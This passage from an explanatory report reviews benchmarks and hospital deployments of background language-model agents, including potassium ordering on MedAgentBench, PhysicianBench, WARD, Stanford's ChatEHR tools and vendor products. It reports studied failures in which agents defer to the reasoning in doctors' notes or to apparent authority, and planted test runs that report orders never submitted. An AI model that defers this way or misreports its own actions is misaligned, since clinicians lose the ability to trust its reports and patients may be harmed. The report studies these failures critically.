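The method did worse on harder material. On a test covering many specialties, the half of the answers rated most certain were right only 55% of the time. A much stronger model raised this to 86%, which was still too low, so the method sent every case to doctors. In patients with liver cancer, accuracy in the most certain half fell from 98.9% to 84.6% when the researchers removed the scans from the records. Running the model again did not help there, because it made the same mistakes each time.

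Qiu and colleagues used past cases, judged diagnoses rather than messages, and did not measure doctors' time. The same score may not find drafts that explain a blood test badly. But the approach can be useful without being perfect. Suppose the clinic with 10 errors in 1,000 drafts sends only the most doubtful half to its doctors, and that half contains 8 of the errors. If the doctors still catch 20% of the errors in the drafts they review, about 8.4 errors reach patients, compared with 8 when they review every draft, but they review half as many drafts. If they spend the saved time on the doubtful drafts and catch 50%, 6 errors reach patients.

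The researchers also recommend hiding the agent's diagnosis from the reviewing doctor by default and showing only the evidence and a warning that the case is uncertain. However, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding doubtful AI output reduced harm overall but led people to miss more problems (false negatives). Without the AI's output to prompt them, they had to notice these problems themselves.

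### The case for a quick look

Supporters of drafting tools can reasonably reply that much of this worry concerns diagnosis, while most result comments are low-risk. If every value is normal, an awkward or slightly wrong explanation does little harm, and a few seconds of review may be enough. Without a draft, clinicians often send no comment at all. One Stanford clinician said they "often used to skip" some results that the drafts now cover, and 42% of those surveyed felt motivated to send comments more often.

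This argument is strong for low-risk results, but someone has to decide which results those are. A man whose haemoglobin falls from 16.5 to 13.8 g/dL in three months is still within the usual range, but he may be bleeding from a bowel cancer. Software could pick out the drafts that need only a glance by using a strict rule, such as all values in range and none much changed since the last test. Even then, a message saying that everything is fine because the results are normal can mislead a patient who still has symptoms.

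The time savings also depend on quick reviews, which risk missing errors. Saving nine seconds per comment adds up to two and a half hours over 1,000 drafts, and a doctor who spent ten more seconds on each would lose all of it. Whether such quick reviews are acceptable depends on how many serious errors doctors make when they write the comments themselves. If they make 12 per 1,000, a drafting tool that lets 8 through is faster and safer. If they make 5, the same tool saves two and a half hours of doctors' time but adds three serious errors.

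## Agents that order treatment in simulated patient records

A clinician can correct a drafted message before anyone else reads it, but an agent that places orders itself removes that step. Researchers have mostly tested such agents in simulated records, where a wrong dose can't harm a patient.

### A potassium task in MedAgentBench

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model agents in a virtual EHR built at Stanford University. The EHR holds the de-identified records of 100 patients, with nearly 800,000 entries. The agent reads and writes through Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard that commercial EHRs also use to exchange data with other software. Physicians wrote the 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories. Some tasks only require the agent to look something up, while others also require it to record a value or place an order.

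The agent gets up to eight rounds for each task. In each round it can request data, submit an entry or order, or finish with an answer. A program then compares the answer with a reference answer and checks any orders against rules for that task. The success rate is the share of tasks the agent passes on its first attempt.

In one task, the agent has to check a patient's most recent potassium level and, if it is low, order replacement potassium and a repeat blood test for 8 am the next day. The protocol prescribes 10 milliequivalents (mEq, the same as millimoles for potassium) for every 0.1 mEq/L below 3.5. The agent has to search the laboratory results with the right code, pick the newest result and compare it with 3.5. If the result is 3.1, the agent should order 40 mEq and the repeat test, and report the value. If it is 4.1, the agent should report the value and order nothing.

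### Wrong time, wrong dose, no need

Agents have made mistakes at most of these steps. *ART* (2026), an analysis of failures on MedAgentBench, found that some agents reported no recent potassium result when the record contained one, probably because they filtered the dates wrongly or searched incompletely. Others retrieved the wrong value or misjudged whether it crossed the threshold. An agent that searches too narrow a time window can leave low potassium untreated, and one that searches too wide a window may treat last month's result.

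In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues describe an agent that ordered the repeat test even when potassium was normal, because it treated "also pair this order" as a separate instruction. They acknowledge that a person could misread it too. They also report that in earlier attempts the agent ordered replacement potassium whatever the result, which could be fatal for a patient like the woman with a potassium of 6.1.

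Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in correct MedAgentBench runs to test whether automatic checks would notice them. Some of the 416 faulty runs had a dose ten times too high or too low, such as 400 mEq instead of 40. Others had the right number but the wrong unit, mg instead of mEq. Because 40 mg of potassium chloride contains about one seventy-fifth of the potassium in 40 mEq, the patient would get almost no treatment. Other runs used another patient's record number, or reported an order the agent never submitted.

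In 38 runs, Ghafouri deleted the step in which the agent looked up the lab result and left the order in place. MedAgentBench's own grader passed all 38, so an agent could get full marks for an order it had no grounds to place, as long as the order happened to be right. Because these errors were planted, they don't show how often agents make such mistakes.

Ghafouri also tried language models as judges. Given only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish faulty runs from sound ones. The share of correct runs flagged fell to about 7% when the judges were also given the agent's requests and the record's replies. Combining the judges with a rule-based checker that could read the full record caught 97% of the planted errors. To audit an ordering agent, a hospital therefore has to log everything the agent looked up as well as what it ordered.

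Only 3 of MedAgentBench's 300 tasks require a drug order, so Ghafouri had to write 15 more to study dosing errors. An agent that never ordered a drug could still score 99%. A high score is good evidence that an agent can find data and avoid ordering treatment when none is needed, but almost no evidence that it gets doses right.

### From 70% to 98%

The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, passed 69.67% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues then raised the score to 91% with GPT-4.1, mainly by improving the software around the model. Newer models have since replaced both. The original agent had to write raw web requests, which often contained syntax errors. The new one had a ready-made tool for each kind of request, a calculator, and instructions to plan before acting. Many of the early failures were therefore technical rather than medical.

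The researchers reached 98% by giving the agent a memory of corrections. A model wrote a short correction for each of up to five failed tasks per category, and the researchers added these to the agent's instructions. For example, the original instruction covered only haemoglobin A1c results more than a year old, so one correction told the agent to order a new test if the patient had never had one. After that correction, the agent also stopped ordering needless repeat potassium tests, although the correction did not mention potassium. This side effect was helpful, but Penda's experience with its prompts suggests that a new instruction could just as easily cause mistakes elsewhere.

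*Cura 1T* (2026) reports a healthcare model's results in its developers' own tests. Before extra training, the model often chose the right action but submitted an order that the record system rejected, for instance because a required field was missing. Training on synthetic examples fixed much of this problem.

| Agent | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (Jiang and colleagues) | Original 300 | 69.7% |
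| GPT-4.1 with better tools (Chen and colleagues) | Original 300 | 91.0% |
| The same agent with memory | Original tasks, some used to build the memory | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 agent on unfamiliar tasks (Chen and colleagues) | 300 new ones | 88.7% |
| Cura 1T, version trained for this test (*Cura 1T*) | MedAgentBench | 97.3% |
| Cura 1T, released version | MedAgentBench | 94.0% |
| Best general-purpose model in the same comparison | MedAgentBench | 93.7% |
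| gpt-oss 120B (Ghafouri) | Original 300 and 15 added | 48% |

In the last row, a weaker model with a basic setup scored below 50% even in a recent test. A published score therefore applies only to the combination of model, tools and instructions tested, and a hospital that changes any of them needs to test the agent again. The 98% score is also inflated, because the agent's memory came from failures on the same ten kinds of task. The 88.7% is probably a better guide to how that agent would handle work it had not seen.

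### Two errors in every hundred

If a hospital's agent checked 5,000 potassium results a day and handled 98% of them correctly, it would make 100 errors a day. If 5% of the results were low and errors were equally likely for all patients, 5 errors would affect the 250 patients with low potassium and 95 would affect patients who needed no treatment.

If all 95 were needless potassium orders, the agent would place them alongside 245 correct ones, and more than a quarter of its orders would be wrong. The same base-rate problem makes most flags false. Requiring a doctor to sign each order would help, but if doctors missed two-thirds of the bad ones, as they did with the drafted replies in the Biro experiment, about 63 needless orders a day would still go through.

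This calculation is pessimistic because many benchmark failures are harmless. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one agent failed a task because it answered "-1" once instead of twice for a patient with no heart rate data. But if only one error in 20 could hurt someone, there would still be five such errors a day. Chen and colleagues suggest that clinical agents need more than 95% accuracy, which would allow up to 250 errors a day at this volume.

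To make only one error a week, the agent would need to be right 99.997% of the time. A benchmark of 300 tasks can't show that, because even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of 1% by the rule of three, or 50 errors a day. Demonstrating an error rate of one in 35,000 would take about 105,000 consecutive tasks without a mistake. Silent testing at this hospital could supply that many in three weeks, if there were a reliable way to check the answers.

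A short conventional program can apply the potassium protocol and will calculate the same dose every time. A hospital could use that program to check the agent or to replace it. A language model's errors are acceptable only in work the program can't do, such as noticing in the notes that a patient with low potassium has failing kidneys and should not get the standard dose.

### Longer tasks with saved orders

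*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder kind of work with 100 tasks adapted from real cases at Stanford in which a primary care doctor had sent a specialist a written question. It saves each order to the record, which a program checks afterwards, whereas MedAgentBench's server acknowledges orders without saving them.

The tasks take an average of 27 requests to the record. If an agent got each request right 98% of the time, and any mistake made the task fail, it would complete only 58% of 27-request tasks (0.98²⁷ = 0.58). To complete 98% of them, it would have to get about 99.93% of requests right.

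GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models, completed 46% of tasks in a single attempt. Given three attempts, it succeeded at least once on about 57% of tasks but all three times on only 28%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score would probably be higher now. The marking was also strict, because an agent had to pass every checkpoint in a task, and tasks averaged nearly seven checkpoints.

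The strictness explains some of the failures. Liu and colleagues analysed two models in detail, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that they rarely reached a wrong conclusion. The models more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. A doctor reviewing the treatment plan might add these, but reviewers seem to find omissions the hardest errors to spot.

When these models failed to place an order correctly, they had usually written the right action in their note but never created the order. This could be worse than doing nothing, because a doctor who reads in the note that the patient is to have a CT scan will assume it has been ordered and may not find out otherwise for weeks. Ordinary software could catch these missing orders by comparing the note with the list of orders.

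### MIRA and the emergency cases

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) has more freedom than the agents in these benchmarks. It takes a patient's history, orders tests, interprets the results, and proposes a diagnosis and treatment. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, it works inside a sealed virtual EHR and can choose from more than 85,000 options across 11 tools. In a study published in Nature in June 2026, Ferber and colleagues tested it on more than 500 real emergency department cases from MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of hospital records.

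Accounts differ on how MIRA compared with physicians. EMJ's *AI Agents Transforming Clinical Decision Support* reports that MIRA diagnosed more accurately than the physicians. TU Dresden (2026), the lead researcher's university, says MIRA performed at the physicians' level and diagnosed more accurately in some areas. EMJ also reports that MIRA's recommendations followed guidelines and that its decisions about drugs and admission were safe.

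The comparison is impressive, but the simulation probably favours the agent. A second AI agent played the patient and shared only information from the real medical record, which was limited to what the original staff had asked about and written down. A real patient may forget to mention an antibiotic or change her story when asked again. The simulation also leaves out much of what an experienced emergency doctor relies on, such as how ill the patient looks.

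MIRA's safety results also come from decisions that were never carried out, so no patient had an unexpected reaction to a drug that the agent had to manage. The computational biologist Alfonso Valencia, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), described MIRA as research rather than a system that hospitals use. According to EMJ, MIRA's developers think such agents may be best suited to routine tasks under supervision, or to recommendations that a physician must approve.

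### What a simulated record leaves out

In most of these tests, the instructions specify which patient to look at and what to do. The potassium task also includes the dosing protocol and the codes for the drug and the test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions in both versions of MedAgentBench were often much more explicit than a busy doctor's would be. A background agent that received the Friday evening potassium result would have no such instructions and would have to decide whether to act on it at all.

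Real records also contain contradictions. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) tests agents on 18,000 questions about 225 patients, and the right answer to some questions is that the evidence is insufficient or conflicting. It also covers entries that are easy to misread, such as a drug order, which does not prove that anyone gave the drug, or a test result marked as entered in error, which is not a negative result. An agent that treats the order as proof could wrongly conclude that a patient with low potassium has already been treated.

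A late result can lead an agent to repeat a treatment. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00, and a doctor who suspects low potassium gives the patient 40 mEq of potassium at 9:30. At 11:00 the laboratory reports a level of 3.1. An agent following the protocol would order another 40 mEq, although the result describes the patient before treatment. To avoid this, the agent has to compare the time of the sample with the times of any doses, including doses that colleagues gave but have not yet recorded. MedAgentBench can't test whether an agent would notice its own earlier order in the record, because the benchmark's server never saves the order.

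Simulations built from past records also have trouble with decisions that differ from what the real doctors did. *ClinEnv* (2026) simulates a hospital stay in stages and shows the agent laboratory results only if it asks for them. If the record has no result for a test at that stage, the agent gets nothing back, so an agent that ordered a better test than the real doctors chose would learn nothing from it.

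### Tests that begin with an event

Some newer benchmarks are closer to the work of a background agent. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARD, which divides 40 real patients' hospital care into 240 decision points. WARD records when each event happened and when its result became available, and at each point the model sees only what clinicians could have seen by then. The model has to identify the important evidence, describe the patient's condition, propose actions, and decide whether to investigate, treat, wait or stop.

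The models often identified evidence without acting on it. Ding and colleagues scored each part with F1, which rises when a model finds more of the items on the physicians' reference list and falls when it adds items that are not on the list. Across 12 models, the median F1 was 48% for relevant evidence, 18% for the patient's condition and 12% for next actions. When models identified a piece of evidence, they failed to make the linked response 74% to 91% of the time.

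These low scores partly reflect the marking, which counts a reasonable action as an error if it is missing from the list, even though physicians often disagree about the right next step. Three physicians who completed 50 of the decision points beat the average model by 19 percentage points on next actions. If the models did about as well on those 50 as on the full set, the physicians scored only about 31%, compared with 25% for the best model overall.

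WARD does test the option of doing nothing. The best model was right 72% of the time about whether to continue, wait or stop. GPT-5.6 Sol, which described patients' conditions best, was right 64% of the time. Identifying what is wrong with a patient and judging when not to intervene seem to be partly separate skills, so a hospital would need to test both.

However, clinicians chose WARD's decision points, so the model never has to work out when something needs attention. *HALO* (2026), a benchmark without a medical focus, tests this by having agents follow a series of timed events and decide when to step in. Its scenario-writing rules require that the agent's help be proportionate to its authority and not duplicate something that would have happened anyway. The second condition would be very useful in a hospital, where a nurse may already have phoned the patient.

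*SuperSenseDoctor*, a medical agent for home monitoring, has a test of this kind. Fixed rules decide when its language model starts work, and they handled 58 of 60 test cases correctly. The system passed 206 of 213 checks across the whole suite, which included 24 scenarios for the model. The test is small, comes from the system's developers, and covers falls and breathing rather than blood tests. There seems to be no published benchmark in which a new laboratory result starts an agent that can place orders.

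A hospital could build a test from its own records by replaying past results in the sequence they became available and counting both needless and missed orders. It would have to choose the cases carefully, because in many of them a doctor had already responded. An agent that saw the doctor's order a few minutes after the result could appear to make good decisions just by agreeing with it.

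## Background language-model tools in hospitals in 2025 and 2026

The language-model tools that run unprompted in real hospitals do much less than MIRA and the other agents in simulated records. They sort patients into lists or draft text, and most start at a set time of day instead of when a result arrives. Several of the published studies come from Stanford Health Care, whose ChatEHR platform gives a language model access to a patient's whole record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that staff built seven "automations" on the platform in a year and a half. Each applies fixed instructions to selected data to do one task, and can run on a trigger, in a batch or when someone calls it.

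### Screening surgical patients the day before

Stanford's surgeons share the care of some patients with hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating people in hospital, in an arrangement called surgical co-management (SCM). A typical candidate is a patient having a hip replaced who also has heart failure and diabetes. Hospitalists used to find these patients by checking the charts of people scheduled for surgery. In *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool*, Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026) describe SCM Navigator, which does the initial screening for three surgical departments.

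Each day, the tool covers the next day's planned operations. Ordinary rules exclude patients whom the hospitalists would not see, such as those going home the same day. For the rest, a language model reads the anaesthetist's assessment and the current drug list and compares them with 16 criteria, including stroke, heart failure, kidney disease and cancer treatment. It labels each patient "affirmative", "maybe" or "negative" and gives evidence from the chart. A second call to the model puts the answer into a standard format, and the software writes it into the EHR. A hospitalist then answers yes or no for each patient and can add a reason for a no.

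The model never chooses what to look up, unlike the one in Sentinel, the home-monitoring agent. Wang and colleagues wanted a tool whose behaviour they could predict and audit, but this design misses any illness mentioned in neither the anaesthetist's note nor the drug list.

Between 22 September 2025 and February 2026, the tool screened 6,193 operations and flagged 1,582 (26%). Fourteen of the 16 hospitalists took part and recorded an answer in 1,077 cases.

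| Tool's label | Operations | Hospitalist recorded an answer | Hospitalist agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,429 | 435 (30%) | 272 (63%) |
| Maybe | 153 | 52 (34%) | 12 (23%) |
| Negative | 4,611 | 590 (13%) | 571 (97%) |
| All | 6,193 | 1,077 (17%) | 855 (79%) |

Wang and colleagues treated the hospitalists' answers as correct and counted both "affirmative" and "maybe" as flags. On that basis, sensitivity was 94%, specificity was 74%, and 58% of flags were correct.

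### Problems with the agreement figures

The 94% sensitivity is probably too high, because hospitalists responded to 30% of the "affirmative" cases but only 13% of the "negative" ones. The patients the tool missed are all among the negatives, so the sample contains too few of them. If the unanswered cases resembled the answered ones with the same label, the tool would have found about 929 suitable patients and missed about 149, a sensitivity of 86%. The same adjustment raises specificity to 87%. These adjusted figures could be too low, though, if hospitalists mostly responded to "negative" cases when they disagreed with the label.

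The study was also unblinded, so hospitalists saw the tool's label and explanation before they gave their own view. A doctor with dozens of charts to check has little reason to open one marked "negative", and a quick "no" is then counted as agreement with the tool. In the 2025 Kenyan study of AI Consult, by contrast, the physicians rated notes without knowing which officers had used the tool.

A hospitalist's "no" was weak evidence that the tool was wrong. Before launch, three of the researchers reviewed 232 past operations and agreed on which patients had been suitable. The doctors on duty had picked out only 55% of the suitable patients, although they had never picked an unsuitable one. Wang and colleagues also checked 30 flags that hospitalists had rejected because the patient did not seem ill enough. The hospitalists had later treated 15 of these patients anyway, and in six of those cases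 the doctor had overlooked a qualifying illness. Six of the other 15 patients also clearly met the criteria.

Other false flags arose because the tool lacked information about the hospital. Of the 203 flags that hospitalists rejected, at least 73 involved a practical obstacle. Thirty patients were going to intensive care or another level of care that hospitalists do not cover, 22 were under the wrong surgical service, 11 belonged to an outside medical group not mentioned in the record, and 10 had their operation changed to an outpatient procedure on the day of surgery. More rules could prevent most of these flags, but not the last 10, because the change came after the tool had run.

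The language model caused only 2 of the 19 apparent misses. In 7 others, the criteria left out a relevant problem, such as active drug use. Two patients had an incomplete anaesthetist's note, 2 developed complications later, and 6 cases were probably mistakes or stray clicks by the hospitalists. A better model would therefore have prevented few of the misses. The tool used o3-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, so this result may reassure hospitals that cannot afford the latest model.

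Wang and colleagues report no patient safety events in the first six months, but their methods do not describe a search for any. They also did not measure whether hospitalists saved time or patients had fewer complications. There is still some reason to expect a benefit, because these flags go to the doctors whose job is to do the screening, whereas the kidney alerts gave unrequested advice to clinicians busy with other things. If the doctors would otherwise have missed almost half of the suitable patients, even an imperfect list could change who receives shared care.

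### Nightly summaries of hospital stays

MedAgentBrief drafts discharge summaries, which doctors write for the clinicians who take over a patient's care after a hospital stay. Stanford tested it in a 24-bed unit from 1 August to 11 October 2025. Every morning the unit's 11 doctors received an email with a new draft for each of their patients, and they could use or ignore the drafts.

According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the model writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then works through the remaining notes in date order, adding what matters and tagging each new statement with its source note so the doctor can check it. A last pass checks for claims that no note supports.

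TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that an AI agent wrote 1,274 draft summaries for 384 discharges, and that doctors used its text in 57% of them. Doctors gave feedback on 100 drafts, finding omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented statements in 2. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm if sent unedited. The omissions included plans for stable long-term conditions and doubts about the diagnosis.

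One doctor rated a draft as likely to cause moderate harm. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the draft described a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent an unrelated infection. A general practitioner reading it could have thought the patient was still being treated for the first infection. Two independent reviewers later judged that the draft posed no risk.

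The 25 omissions are probably an undercount, since doctors can report only the gaps they notice. April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the researchers, found the drafts most useful for complicated patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the admission but which the primary care team needed to know about. However, a doctor who has just met a patient is also badly placed to notice what the draft leaves out.

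The doctors believed the tool saved more than 10 minutes per summary. The EHR's logs showed a saving of at most about three minutes, which was not statistically significant. Scores for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20, and the researchers suggest that editing a draft feels less tiring than starting from nothing. That is plausible, but only 10 doctors answered the survey, two of them felt worse, and there was no comparison group without the tool.

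MedAgentBrief stayed in routine use for six months after the pilot. Stanford switched it off in April 2026, before a similar tool arrived from its EHR supplier, Epic. The researchers plan to develop a way to evaluate suppliers' tools, but so far the hospital has published evidence only about MedAgentBrief.

### Tests on past cases

A hospital can test a tool on old records before launch. Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, did this for blood cultures, which doctors often order when they are not needed. An infectious disease specialist had already judged 67 orders from 2024, rating 31 appropriate and 36 inappropriate. Two language-model agents then audited the same orders. The first read each note written before the order and looked for reasons that justified a culture, and the second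 checked the first one's work.

The agents recognised 77% of the appropriate orders but only 36% of the inappropriate ones. Overall they were right 55% of the time, compared with 54% if they had called every order inappropriate.

Part of the problem was how the researchers combined the answers. If the agents found a justification in any note, the order counted as appropriate, and some patients had nearly 500 notes. If an agent wrongly finds a justification in 5% of notes, the chance of at least one such mistake is 64% with 20 notes (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 92% with 50. Requiring a majority of notes to agree raised specificity to 97%, but the agents then recognised none of the appropriate orders, because a valid justification usually appears in only a few notes.

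The agents also tended to agree with whoever seemed to be in charge. When the first agent was told that it was judging doctors' orders, it consistently sided with the doctors. When the second agent was warned that the first might make errors, it overruled the first in nearly every case. More neutral wording reduced this, but the agents still leaned towards the care team. The word "sepsis" appeared in 34% of their explanations for calling an order appropriate and in 9% of their other explanations, although many patients whom doctors suspect of having sepsis turn out not to have it.

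This tendency is a serious problem for any background agent that reads notes, because the notes contain the reasoning the agent is supposed to check. An agent asked whether a potassium of 6.1 needs action may read "likely spoiled sample, repeat on Monday" and agree. The study was small and used small models from 2024, which newer models have surpassed. But it would be unwise to assume that newer models don't have this tendency without testing them on local records.

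Accuracy on old records is also a poor measure of how mistakes affect patients, because a needless blood culture and a missed bloodstream infection each count as one error. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* describes a Dutch plan to estimate how much harm a blood culture algorithm's errors could have done to past patients, and how severe that harm would have been. The researchers will use the results to decide whether to put the algorithm into practice.

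### Silent testing and staged release

Tests on past cases can miss problems that appear in live use, as happened with Stanford's surgical tool. On the 232 past operations, the tool matched the researchers' judgment 96% of the time, partly because they had refined its instructions on those same operations. Its specificity was at least 95% in that test but 74% in live use. The two figures use different reference standards, but some of the drop came from unexpected events such as late schedule changes.

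Silent testing on live data, with the output hidden, would have exposed some of these problems earlier. It would also have solved the blinding problem, since the hospitalists would have made their choices without seeing the tool's. At about 40 operations a day, the tool would have screened 1,000 in less than a month. During that delay, however, the doctors would have gone on missing suitable patients.

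Penda Health's 2025 study of AI Consult is a documented example of silent testing, although Penda ran the tool silently for a comparison group and not only as a check before launch. The comparison showed how much difference the visible alerts made, but it also raised an ethical problem. For example, the officer who saw the young adult with chest pain could not see the tool's red alerts. A hospital that tests silently has to decide beforehand whether someone will watch for such cases and step in.

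Stanford released ChatEHR's chat window in stages, widening access as it fixed problems. Clinicians open the window to ask questions about a patient's record. According to Shah and colleagues (2026), 15 people tried it in January 2025 and more than 150 by June. In response to their comments, the developers added live data and records from other hospitals, and let users choose the period the model should read. In September 2025 Stanford opened it to about 7,000 doctors and advanced practice clinicians and asked them to watch a training video that stressed checking its answers.

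The stages did not remove the errors. Shah and colleagues estimate that each summary from the chat window contained an average of 0.73 statements that the record did not support and 1.60 that contradicted it. In their example of a contradiction, the summary gives a laboratory value as 5.0 when the record has 3.5. If the test were potassium, those values would be the top and bottom of the usual range, so a patient close to having low potassium would appear close to having high potassium.

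Hospitals can also stage a rollout by type of patient. *ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* (Tsering, 2026) describes a Stanford tool that reads notes to find possible infections after surgery and lists them for quality reviewers. It began with bowel operations, and Stanford plans to add hysterectomy and 26 other procedures. A related evaluation, *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues), reports that a small language model identified every infection and cut manual screening by 66%, although its specificity was only 69%. Many false positives are tolerable here because a reviewer would otherwise have read every chart.

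A small first stage will usually miss rare errors. One of ChatEHR's early pilots summarised the records of 29 patients for three doctors. Even if all 29 summaries had been perfect, the true error rate could have been as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. Stanford therefore keeps testing after launch. When a supplier updates or withdraws a language model, staff rerun each automation on a set of cases with known answers. They also periodically fetch some of those patients' records again and compare them with the originals. This would reveal a change in the laboratory's code for potassium, for example. A tool that searched for the old code would find nothing and stop flagging results, without showing clinicians an error message.

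### Products on sale in late 2026

Most public information about commercial agents comes from the companies that sell them. Epic announced Agent Factory, a platform that lets hospitals build and run their own agents without writing code. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that early adopters already use it and that Epic plans a wide release in 2027. Epic's example is an agent at ECU Health that summarises requests to transfer patients and, by its estimate, saves 20 hours a week.

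A platform like this shifts much of the testing to the hospital. Each new agent has its own instructions and data, and the MedAgentBench scores showed that results from one combination do not carry over to another. Stanford has data scientists to build test sets and rerun them, but many smaller hospitals that use Epic do not.

Epic's closest feature to a background agent for test results works on radiology reports. Epic (2026) says that at The Christ Hospital, its assistant Art extracts incidental findings from these reports and "drives follow-up". Incidental findings are unexpected ones, such as a spot on the lung in a scan for a broken rib. Epic reports an early detection rate for lung cancer of 69% at the hospital, compared with a national average of 46%. Epic does not explain in its announcement how Art drives the follow-up or whether a clinician approves each step.

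The comparison is weak evidence that Art helps patients. The hospital may already have been finding more cancers early before it had Art, and the announcement gives no earlier figure. The share of cancers found early can also rise without any fall in advanced cancers. Suppose a hospital finds 100 lung cancers a year, 46 of them early. If reading every incidental finding turns up 74 more small cancers, 120 of 174 will be early, which is 69%, but there will still be 54 advanced cases. Some of the extra cancers might have grown so slowly that they would never have caused illness. The number of advanced cancers before and after the change would be more useful. The idea may still be a good one, since the Houston study of veterans found that missed imaging results had delayed 11 cancer diagnoses.

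Oracle, another large EHR supplier, sells an agent that listens to the visit and queues draft orders for tests, drugs and referrals. A physician reviews and approves them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. The agent uses the physician's past orders and favourites, which probably makes its drafts more acceptable but could also reproduce a doctor's bad habits. Oracle claims the agent has saved physicians more than 200,000 hours, but Stanford's experience with estimated and logged times is a reason to ask how Oracle measured them.

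Heidi, known for software that writes notes from recorded visits, launched agents in October 2026. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) describes agents that search a practice's whole patient list for overdue blood tests, screening and vaccinations, and present drafts for a clinician to sign off. A practice can schedule these searches to run automatically. Similar searches for missing follow-up in the veterans' clinics had some success in trials, but the output there went to staff who contacted the clinicians. An overdue test is also a different problem from an abnormal result that nobody has acted on.

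| Tool | What starts it | What the clinician does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's surgical screening | The day before surgery | Answers yes or no | Prospective, unblinded study |
| Stanford's hospital course summaries | Every night | Uses, edits or ignores the draft | Pilot with no comparison group |
| Stanford's result comments | A new test result | Edits and sends the draft | Survey of users |
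| Epic's follow-up of incidental findings | Apparently a radiology report | Not stated | Company's figure |
| Epic's Agent Factory | Depends on the agent | Depends on the agent | Company's estimates |
| Oracle's drafted orders | The conversation during a visit | Approves each order | Company's figure |
| Heidi's agents | A schedule or a clinician's request | Signs off the draft | Company's description |

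Only two of the tools in the table appear to start from new results, one that drafts a comment for the patient and one that handles scans. There seems to be no publicly documented language-model product that starts when a blood result arrives, decides whether it needs action and queues an order. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* mentions agents at Ochsner Health, a US health system, that continuously review primary care clinicians' patients and may come close to doing this. In live care, most software that reacts to blood results by itself is still an older type, such as creatinine rules and Epic's sepsis model.

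Scheduled runs work for surgery because everyone knows when the decision is due, but they would work badly for urgent results. With a midnight run, the potassium of 6.1 that the laboratory reported at 5:40 pm on a Friday would not be processed for more than six hours. If the patient's kidneys were also failing, the delay could leave no time for a safe response.

### Moving faster or waiting

Epic argues that health systems are adopting AI too slowly. Carl Dvorak, president of Epic International, told customers in August 2026 that patients already use AI widely and could lose patience with their health systems. According to Fierce Healthcare, he urged customers to find a path forward instead of "another reason to wait", and warned that others would find one if they did not.

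Executives at two large US health systems were more cautious in February 2026. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine in Chicago told Becker's Hospital Review that the technology was "still in the first inning" for high-stakes clinical work, where tolerance for error is "essentially zero". Northwestern had used agents successfully for administration, documentation support and coding. Jane Moran of Mass General Brigham said governance and monitoring had to come first and that her organisation had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. Both spoke six months before Dvorak, so their plans may have changed.

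Starting with tasks where a mistake does little harm seems to be common. Participants in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, agreed on this approach and said that agents had not succeeded at autonomous diagnosis or at intervening in emergencies. HonorHealth in Arizona has gone a little further and uses agents to follow up with patients after discharge, but it told Becker's that it was not yet extending them to other departments.

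Dvorak has a commercial interest in speed, but he is right that delay can also harm patients. Clinicians at the veterans' clinics failed to follow up about 7% of abnormal results in time, and Stanford's doctors overlooked almost half of the patients suited to shared care. Tools should therefore not be held to a standard of zero error, which current care does not meet either. Dvorak's argument is weaker as a case for clinical agents, because patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms want quick, understandable answers, and faster replies to their messages would meet that need better than an agent that orders potassium.

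The harm a mistake can do also differs greatly between the tools. If Stanford's screening tool misses a patient, the ward can still call a hospitalist when she becomes ill, and the tool probably misses fewer patients than the doctors did without it. If an agent orders potassium for a patient who already has too much, there may be no time to correct the mistake. A hospital could reasonably follow Dvorak's advice for the first kind of tool and Shelley's for the second.

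## Who is liable when a clinician follows or overrules a flag

Most background tools in hospitals leave the final decision to a clinician, so a harmed patient is likely to sue that clinician, the hospital or both. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, and much of the evidence on how juries might treat it comes from experiments in which members of the public read about an invented lawsuit and judge the doctor.

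### Jurors and a missed brain bleed

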